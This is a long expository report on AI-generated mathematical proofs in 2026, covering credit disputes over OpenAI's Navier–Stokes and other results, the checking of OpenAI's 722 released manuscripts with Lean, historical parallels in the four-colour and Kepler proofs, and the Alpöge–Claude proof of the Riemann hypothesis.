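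OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, according to Bubeck, while its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Altman, by contrast, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different.

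The similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, the agents could read published papers, and anyone assigned statement C would look for a useful force. A hint that forcing was the promising route could still have saved OpenAI a lot of searching. Buckmaster's evidence for such a hint consists of the tips and the timing, but the timing also fits OpenAI's account of a vague rumour.

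The model may also have been trained on the pair's data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked on the call whether OpenAI had trained the model on these sessions and received no answer. OpenAI says in its announcement that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that, "while unlikely", it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Neither side has shown that the pair's data indirectly influenced the solution.

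The two sides also differ over what OpenAI said on the calls about its own role. Buckmaster says he was first told that the model had simply been given the problem statement. He says this was then corrected: a whole team had worked on the problem, had tried easier ones first, and had used Codex to write the prompt he had seen. OpenAI's announcement also describes a team effort with easier problems and prompts built from earlier results, which supports the corrected account but doesn't establish what was said on the calls.

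The last dispute concerns authorship. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result and crediting its model, and Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor. COIN360 quotes Bubeck as replying that he "never ever" asked for Alpöge to be removed "from authorship of his own work". These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because Buckmaster was describing a paper about OpenAI's proof, while Bubeck's denial concerned Alpöge's own work. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, the answer was "Why would you ruin your career?" Axios attributes this alleged remark to Bubeck. OpenAI has denied the allegations in general.

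### Soficity and Yang–Mills

Mathematicians have raised two other complaints about credit for OpenAI's results. One concerns Mikhail Gromov's question of whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table with as few errors as one likes. Nobody had found a non-sofic group until August, when OpenAI announced one among its ten results.

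Andreas Thom of Dresden and his colleague Gabor Kun had discussed the problem with ChatGPT, and they believe that OpenAI's model absorbed those discussions. Torres (2026), in *No. 025* of a newsletter about AI and science, summarizes a post that relays Thom's account and suggests that the two complaints form a pattern, but two unproven allegations don't establish one. Outsiders can't test Thom's belief because they can't see what OpenAI trained on, and even with the data it would be hard to tell which conversation shaped which step of a proof. The belief is also hard for OpenAI to disprove, because it can more easily show that nobody opened a file than that training had no effect.

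The complaint about Yang–Mills theory concerns published work. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that this theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI named a group led by the physicist David Gross to examine and explain the proof. The group accepted it but found, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. This is the best established of the three complaints, since anyone can compare a paper with the literature. It is also the easiest to fix, because OpenAI can add the missing citations.

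### Who is the author?

The title page of the Navier–Stokes paper lists one author, "OPENAI". *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides who supplied the strategy and what the company's mathematicians and the agents each did. OpenAI's announcement partly answers this by describing the prompts and the division of work, but it doesn't name the people responsible.

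Names matter because readers expect an author to be able to explain a proof. Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, argues that for three centuries publication simultaneously announced a result, identified the contributors, and demonstrated that somebody understood it. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the Euler proof to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call. When Gamburd wrote his essay, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages of OpenAI's paper. A committee could still learn something about Buckmaster from the Euler proof, but the name on OpenAI's paper does not identify a person it could assess.

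Lean can help with only some of this. Torres cites the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who observes that formal proofs have begun to serve as timestamps in priority disputes. Torres also cites the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argues that a Lean check can't settle credit or show that the discovery process was fair. A timestamp shows when somebody had a complete proof but not where the idea came from, and the people who supplied the idea may never have had a complete proof.

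### Priority between a person and a company

Mathematicians have always raced one another, and some work harder when they hear that a rival is close, but the race is different when one side can buy 10,000 agents for a weekend. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent a few weeks making their proof readable, as mathematicians expect authors to do, and this left them vulnerable to being scooped. They published early, and Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". If others conclude that they should publish a Lean file first and explain it later, priority will go to the people who do the least to help readers.

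OpenAI offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognize their priority, but only after its own proof was finished, when Buckmaster could no longer ask the company to wait. Nobody owns a famous problem, and OpenAI had no duty to leave a Millennium problem alone because of a rumour. Mathematicians who hear that a colleague is close to a result often hold back or get in touch first, as a courtesy between people who will meet again and may referee each other's papers. A company depends much less on such goodwill, but the criticism OpenAI received, including a declaration by 25 Fields medallists three days later, suggests it has some reason to care.

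The European Mathematical Society welcomed the result as a milestone but said the model's lack of general accessibility was a major problem. If only one company can use the strongest model, others can't compete for the same theorem on equal terms, and a hiring committee that rewards mathematicians for proving a result first will partly be rewarding them for having access to the model.

### Can a prize go to a machine-found result?

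A proof found by a machine can meet all of the Clay Institute's conditions, which concern publication, time and acceptance. Deciding who should receive the money is harder. The candidates for Navier–Stokes include OpenAI, the staff who directed the agents, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who did not prove the final theorem but whose method came closest before August. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a related theorem. The Riemann hypothesis has a named candidate, Alpöge, but he has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

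Credit for earlier work was already an issue in 2010, when Perelman turned down his Millennium prize and said that Richard Hamilton, who had devised the method Perelman used, had contributed no less than he had. If prize committees reward the last step, they will increasingly reward a machine or its owner, because machines are good at completing programmes that people have started. To reward the whole programme, they have to judge how much each idea contributed, which is a matter of opinion, unlike the correctness of a theorem.

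Tao thinks the age of the lone hero in mathematics is ending. The Navier–Stokes result fits his view well, since the proof drew on decades of published work, a method developed by two people in Spain, a team of engineers and thousands of agents. Mathematicians' habit of honoring individuals is slower to change. Buckmaster took care to share the credit, but then proposed that Martínez-Zoroa receive a Fields Medal, which is awarded to individuals.

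### Is it safe to discuss unpublished ideas with a model?

Researchers can reduce the risk through their choice of account or settings. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training. Mathematicians can therefore avoid the most obvious risk, that a model is trained on their work, as long as the company keeps to its policy. Running a freely downloadable model on their own computers would remove the need to trust the company, but such models are weaker.

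Account settings cannot protect against rumours. OpenAI says that a rumour was enough to start its effort, and the rumour was inaccurate. Just knowing that a problem can probably be solved is valuable, because it justifies spending millions of dollars on an attempt. This helps a human rival much less, since a person still needs months to act on it.

Gamburd fears that mathematicians will respond by hiding their work. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano his solution of the cubic equation only after Cardano swore to keep it secret, and Isaac Newton later sent his method of calculus to Leibniz as an anagram. Journals made this secrecy unnecessary by giving credit to whoever published first. A mathematician who now expects a company to finish any promising idea within a weekend has a reason to keep quiet until the work is complete. Secrecy would especially harm graduate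 students, who need to talk about their problems to learn.

### The Leiden Declaration

Some mathematicians began working on rules before the dispute. In September 2025 five researchers, among them the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh, held a workshop in Leiden on machines and mathematical research. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the organizers (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI companies use mathematicians' work in an opaque way that threatens the norms of attribution. They called for a "living statement of ethical principles" that professional societies would keep up to date, and a group at the workshop began to draft one.

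The Leiden Declaration answers the questions about credit with three principles: authors should be human, they should disclose how they used AI, and they should attribute the ideas they build on. Each would have changed something in the Navier–Stokes case:

- **Human authorship** would have put people's names on the title page in place of a company's, and those people would have had to answer for the proof.
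- **Disclosure** would have covered the prompts, the number of agents and the hours, most of which OpenAI published anyway. Commelin and colleagues also wanted disclosure of training data, which is the information that Buckmaster asked for.
- **Attribution** would have required credit for Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, whom OpenAI did cite. In the Yang–Mills case it would have required more than OpenAI gave.

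There are good objections to relying on such principles. Commelin and colleagues did not intend their proposed statement to be binding, and an AI company doesn't need a university post or a journal's approval to announce a theorem. Human authorship could also become a formality if people sign proofs they haven't understood, which would give hiring committees worse information than a byline that honestly names OpenAI. Attribution is also technically difficult because a model may reproduce an idea without any record of its source, and its users can cite only the sources they recognize.

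The principles would work better for university mathematicians, who depend on one another's good opinion. A department could ask candidates what a model contributed to each paper and have them explain the proofs at a blackboard. Journals could refuse papers unless a named person takes responsibility for them. Companies that want the Clay prize, or any other honour that requires journal publication, would then have to follow the same rules. OpenAI, however, has said it doesn't intend to claim the Clay prize for Navier–Stokes.

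## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts: who checks and reads the proofs

Specialists had 166 pages to read when OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. Four weeks later, on 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts from the same internal model on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They concern 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. On 21 September, in its statement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI had already reported more than 100 solved problems and admitted that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

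The 372 problems are about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 that the model attempted, mostly with a single prompt each. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. A week of a specialist's time costs more than that, so a proof can now be cheaper to find than to read. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which people can sometimes check by hand, as they did for the Jacobian conjecture. To check most of the others, somebody has to follow a general argument.

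### Errors and mismatched statements

OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

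Within a few days, people had found errors in 17 of the 722 papers. That is a low rate, and Leech and colleagues consider repairing such errors normal in research mathematics, but it leaves out undetected errors, including any in papers that nobody had looked at.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, explains that before trusting such code, a reader has to establish that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An author who forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean would reject every attempted proof. But if a misstatement happens to be true, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and the error could go unnoticed.

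For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI supplied the code alongside the paper and never claimed that it proved more. Xena suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Seven experts on formal proof also found that many of the written and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*).

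Somebody also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof. According to Xena, the October code will probably pass all of these tests, but as of 12 November nobody had applied them systematically.

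The same gap between paper and code appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI found a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of which functions on it are smooth. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the six accompanying papers give infinitely many.

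### How interesting are the results?

Leech and colleagues found 90 of the solved problems on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal.

Specialists who have commented on their own fields are impressed. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026), the probabilist Olle Häggström links to five of the papers on percolation, the theory of how a liquid gets through a randomly porous material. He had worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s and failed to solve them. Avigad and colleagues severely criticize the presentation but call the mathematics "astonishing and important".

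One paper gives a faster Fourier transform, the standard way of breaking a signal into frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps, and the new one replaces log n with log n raised to a power barely below 1. The saving is far too small to be useful in practice, but the result shows that the usual method isn't the best possible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct application of any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could find many uses for them, some practical. If he is right, much of the release's value depends on whether people read it.

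### The critics and OpenAI's answer

On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect the subject from AI, called the release a show of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it said in a statement. 金融界 reports that Tao shared the statement. Aaronson observed that people online had mocked the line about mathematicians not asking for the work, and imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his strange identities.

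Aaronson's joke is a fair answer to anyone who thinks theorems should be proved only by invitation. The group's argument about labour is stronger, because OpenAI alone decided to publish 722 papers on one day and left much of the checking to people it doesn't pay.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. OpenAI had published the number of problems attempted, so he was wrong about the failure rate. But he was mostly right about the procedure, since OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results.

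OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before the release. OpenAI promised to improve citations and write more clearly in future, and to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper with errors it couldn't fix.

By 26 October OpenAI had changed its approach. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people still have to turn into understanding. For the three new discoveries it announced that day, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study the results and advise on how to release them. In doing so, OpenAI conceded much of what its critics had said. But each of the three results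 needed its own set of experts, and the earlier release contained 372 results.

### Tao's five stages

Tao offers a way to see where the work piles up. He begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it that wouldn't help mathematics. He ends with five stages:

1. Generation: someone finds a proof. If this were the only goal, it would reward the many false proofs of famous conjectures that mathematicians receive by email.
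2. Verification: a person or a program such as Lean confirms that the proof is correct. Even then, there may be nobody who can explain it.
3. Exposition: someone writes the proof up so that others can follow it. Tao finds that AI models write fluently but often dwell on trivial steps, hurry past the new idea and fail to connect it with earlier work.
4. Acceptance and publication: editors and referees judge the result, and other mathematicians begin to use it in their own work.
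5. Canonicalization: over years, mathematicians find the right generality and the best proof, connect the result with its neighbours and put it in textbooks.

Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one that AI can speed up least. AI models also depend on it, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had already tidied up.

Results pass through such a chain only as fast as the slowest stage allows. Suppose authors in some field write 90 papers a year and referees can handle 100, so no backlog forms. If AI raises the output to 900 while referees still handle 100, the backlog grows by 800 papers a year. If Lean then takes over enough of the checking for referees to handle 300, the backlog still grows by 600 a year. Three times as many papers also reach the people who write surveys and textbooks, whose work Lean doesn't speed up.

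Tao calls this state "proof abundance." Journals, prizes, hiring rules and the convention of crediting whoever proves a result first all developed when proofs were scarce, and he expects them to work badly when proofs are plentiful. Even before AI, papers were getting longer and more specialized, and referees were overworked.

### Sixteen years of reading

If an expert needs 40 hours to read one manuscript, the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 working years at 1,800 hours a year. The 40-hour figure is only a guess, and real times would vary from an afternoon to several months.

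To estimate how much time Lean saves, assume also that the expert spends half of the 40 hours confirming the steps and half understanding the idea. If a Lean proof covers the main theorem, the expert can replace the 20 hours of confirming steps with 2 hours of comparing the formal statement with the written one. At one theorem per manuscript, about 252 manuscripts (290 minus 38) have such a proof.

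| Situation | Hours per manuscript | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lean proofs | 40 | 28,880 | 16.0 |
| Lean proofs for 252 manuscripts, roughly as released | 22 or 40 | 24,344 | 13.5 |
| Lean proofs for all 722 | 22 | 15,884 | 8.8 |
| Lean proofs for all, and explanations that halve the time needed to understand them | 12 | 8,664 | 4.8 |

Under these assumptions, even perfect formalization removes less than half of the work. People still have to compare the statements and understand the proof. Lean also can't be used to determine whether the result matters.

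If 722 experts each took one manuscript, they would finish the sixteen years of reading in a week. Not every paper needs close study either, and many papers by human authors find very few readers. But only a handful of people can read a given manuscript at this level, and they also have students to teach and other papers to referee. Specialists in percolation had at least five papers to read at once. They could start with the most important ones, but choosing those also takes some reading, and Avigad and colleagues found most of the write-ups "impenetrable". OpenAI can run many copies of its model in parallel and produce another batch before anyone has finished reading the first.

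### Journals, arXiv and new venues

The statistician Vincent Runge writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) that the first scientific journals, founded in 1665, recorded who had found a result first, certified it, made it known and archived it. In 1991 arXiv, a free site where mathematicians post papers before publication, took over making results known, and its dates now often settle who was first. OpenAI's repository also makes results known, records who was first and archives them, with rules for citation and a public list of corrections, but it can't independently certify OpenAI's own work. OpenAI says it is still looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the advisory group's guidelines.

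arXiv has moderators but no referees. Since 2023 it has told authors that they are fully responsible for text they write with AI and may not list an AI tool as an author. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce. That rule didn't cover mathematics, and it wouldn't have stopped a paper with a new theorem.

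Many journals now have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI. Disclosure may help referees decide what to check more closely, but it doesn't give them more time to check it. The Leiden Declaration recommends that authors disclose their use of AI and also supply formal proofs where they can, so that referees have less to do.

Tao lists several projects that could take on part of the work. Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs, helps with verification. *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal that publishes videos of research talks, helps with exposition, although it needs referees of its own. The format suits Tao's proposed rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. Strictly applied, this rule would probably have kept most of the October manuscripts out of journals until someone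 had learned them well enough to give such a talk.

### Could AI referee and explain the proofs?

One reply is that the queue will soon disappear because models will referee and explain proofs as well as they find them.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify a paper. Buzzard, who introduces the post, suspects he wouldn't have believed this in 2024. If authors routinely verify their papers this way, referees will also save time on papers written by people, and could use that time to understand the new results.

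theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a writer who found most of the October papers hard to read even for experts. A colleague of the writer then asked Claude to improve the paper on the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation, and got a better version. The writer wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. One rewritten paper is thin evidence, but it suggests that some of the bad writing came from haste and that today's models could already improve it.

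Tao also expects AI explanations to improve, but he thinks they can become too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces that show the reader where to slow down, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. A model that polishes every step equally removes these traces, which makes the text harder to learn from, even though it reads easily. Authors can also describe their false starts, whereas the companies keep most of their models' attempts private. OpenAI could fix part of this by publishing the attempts behind every result instead of only ten results.

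The reply is weakest on acceptance. Tao would let journals use AI as a filter, much as they use plagiarism software, to flag papers with poor verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, but he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees. When a specialist referees a paper, at least one person besides the author learns what is in it, even if the specialist is tired and a model might well have written a better report. If different models write, referee and explain a proof, the journal can publish a correct and readable paper whose contents no mathematician knows.

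Some people may not mind this. Aaronson recognizes that one could leave the understanding and the applications to AI models as well, and then there would be no need to wait for human readers. Runge proposes something in between, though he calls the plan speculative. Papers would exist to help people understand mathematics, while a publicly owned AI system, the "Mathematical Universal Machine", would measure progress by the probability that it proves a given theorem within a given computing budget. If that probability rose from 10 to 40 per cent once the system had absorbed a new paper, the paper's author would get credit for the difference. Referees would no longer have to rank papers, but an author could earn full credit for a paper that helped the machine and taught people nothing.

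Experience with formal proofs suggests how people and AI might share the later stages. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems about the densest way to pack spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case so that others could build on it, but this was more trouble than it was worth. They threw the code away and wrote a better version, still with plenty of help from AI.

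## The four-colour theorem and the Riemann hypothesis: proofs too long for people to read

Fifty years before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, mathematicians first had to decide what to do with a proof that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used about 1,200 hours of computing time to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Francis Guthrie had suggested this in 1852 after colouring a map of the English counties.

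### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

We can turn a map into a network by drawing a dot for each country and linking two dots if their countries share a border. Linked dots must then have different colours. Extra links can only make the colouring harder, so we can add them until they divide the whole plane into triangles. If some network of this kind needed five colours, we could choose one with as few dots as possible, and four colours would be enough for every smaller network. Appel and Haken had to show that this smallest exception can't exist.

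Their strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, who published a supposed proof in 1879. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2 for a network with V dots, E links and F regions, including the region outside. Every triangle has three links and every link borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Putting this into Euler's formula gives 6V − 2E = 12. So if we score each dot as 6 minus its number of links, the scores add up to 12. At least one dot must have a positive score, so it has five links or fewer. Mathematicians call a set of patterns, or configurations, unavoidable if every network contains at least one of them. Dots with three, four or five links form such a set.

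A configuration is reducible if the smallest exception can't contain it. A dot with three links is reducible because one can remove it, colour the smaller network, and put the dot back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. If the dot has four links, its neighbours may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and swapped red and green throughout the patch of red and green dots connected to it. If the green neighbour lies outside this patch, the swap frees red for the missing dot. If it lies inside, a path of red and green dots cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the patch connected to the blue neighbour frees blue instead.

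Kempe made two swaps at once for a dot with five links. Eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that one swap can spoil the other. Mathematicians then began to replace this single dot with configurations of several dots, each configuration surrounded by a ring. To prove a configuration reducible, they show that every colouring of the ring extends to the dots inside, after some swaps if necessary. For some configurations, they must also substitute a smaller piece. In 1913 George Birkhoff proved by hand that a configuration of four dots inside a ring of six is reducible. A ring of six has 31 essentially different colourings. Appel and Haken needed rings of up to 14 dots, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 such colourings.

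They also had to show that their set of configurations was unavoidable. They did this with Heinrich Heesch's method of discharging, which treats the scores as electric charge. Rules move charge from dots with five links to neighbours with seven or more. The total stays at 12, so some dot must end up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken listed every neighbourhood in which this could happen and looked for a reducible configuration in each. Where they found none, they changed the rules. They finished with 487 rules and 1,834 configurations. A computer tested the configurations, and the two men and their children checked the discharging by hand on hundreds of pages of diagrams.

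### Forty years of getting used to it

Haken's son Armin, then a graduate student at Berkeley, gave a talk about the proof. According to Robin Wilson's history *Four Colours Suffice*, listeners over forty couldn't believe the part done by computer, while those under forty couldn't believe the 700 pages done by hand. The hand-made part did contain an error, which Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found in 1981 when he checked about 40 per cent of it. Appel and Haken repaired the error.

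Wilson also writes that a head of department kept the pair away from his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof, because they could no longer be the first to prove the theorem.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem was changing what "proof" means. Until then mathematicians had been able to survey a proof, meaning go through it from beginning to end, but nobody could survey the reducibility tests. The evidence for them was a computer's output, which made them an experiment like those in physics. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a valid step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

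Other philosophers replied that a long calculation by hand is also an experiment, since it relies on the person making no mistakes. Schmidt's discovery supports them. But Tymoczko's argument explains why many mathematicians who believed the theorem still disliked the proof, because they learned nothing about why four colours are enough from a report that 1,834 tests had succeeded.

In the mid-1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof, gave up, and made their own. They used the same strategy with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and used a computer for the discharging too. Anyone with a good workstation could repeat the whole check in a few hours. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof of this version, about 60,000 lines long, in a language called Coq. He also formally proved that the programs work correctly,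 so a sceptic had to trust only the small core of Coq.

Graph theory, the study of such networks, did well after its most famous open problem was solved. Robertson and Seymour spent the next decades on a series of more than twenty papers about which networks contain which others. In 1993 they and Thomas used the four-colour theorem to prove the next case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a 1943 generalization of the theorem. Discharging became a standard tool. The head of department was right that no proof short enough to check by hand would appear soon, but wrong that good people would have nothing to do. They had new questions that only people could work on, which number theorists may not have now.

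Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture went through similar stages. The conjecture, made in 1611, says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, that combined about 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years their leader reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but had run out of energy to check the rest. Hales responded by organizing a formal proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that its 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years.

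### What the Riemann hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers up to a million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes up to x is never much larger than the square root of x. For a million, the precise bound is about 550.

Riemann reached this question through the zeta function, which is the sum

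ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains how Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. The factor for 2 contains the terms for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the factor for 3 contains the terms for the powers of 3, and multiplying all the factors gives the term for every whole number exactly once. The function therefore holds information about the primes.

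Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers and studied where its value is zero. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians understand completely, each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 1/2 gives a wave that grows roughly like √x, while one with real part 0.6 would give a wave that grows like x^0.6, which is sixteen times larger at a trillion. The hypothesis is that all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible control over the error. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives the same control when counting primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

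### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

An earlier attempt had failed. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the model had tried 650 ideas without success and then proved a better lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis. He may well have been right about those methods, because the November proof took a different route.

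This route began with a version of the Riemann hypothesis that André Weil had already proved in the 1940s, for equations over finite number systems. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler argument for many cases. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

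Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among ordinary whole numbers, since one can't differentiate a whole number. In October Alpöge steered Claude towards a setting in which something similar might work. Claude proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift replaces one more repeat. For primes up to x the chain has about √x lifts, or a thousand when x is a million. Alpöge recognized this as the surprising idea, and from then on Claude often worked beyond Alpöge's expertise.

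Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. The chains of lifts give a ceiling. Take certain weighted counts of primes and subtract their expected size. A combination of these with positive weights stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is as small as one likes. The ceiling holds throughout certain windows, such as 10,000 to a million, and there are such windows as far out as one wants.
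2. Suppose there were a zero with real part 0.6. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling is x^0.59, so the wave from this zero would eventually break through it. The positive weights prevent the wave from cancelling out. Hence no zero lies to the right of 1/2.
3. The zeros are symmetric, so a zero at 0.4 would require another at 0.6. None lies to the left either.

Specialists know the last two parts well. The difficulty is in the first, which draws on a great deal of modern number theory.

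In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls Terence Tao saying in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. So far the proof looks like a new connection. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the chess computer Deep Blue's search through moves. The comparison fits the 650 failed ideas better than it fits the weeks in which an expert chose the direction.

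### Certifying a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 26 working years to read them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. Alpöge decided not to post a prose version, which came to more than 250,000 pages.

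The statement was short enough for people to check, and computers checked the rest. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day on four grounds:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody had tailored it to this proof.
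- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. A library this big could quietly redefine a term and make the theorem trivial. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. It contains only logical steps and no code that could run, so it couldn't tamper with the checkers.

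Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo. One independent program checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. A person who made one slip per 100,000 would have made about fifteen. Rubinstein also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because a single extra assumption hidden among 17 million lines could have invalidated the proof.

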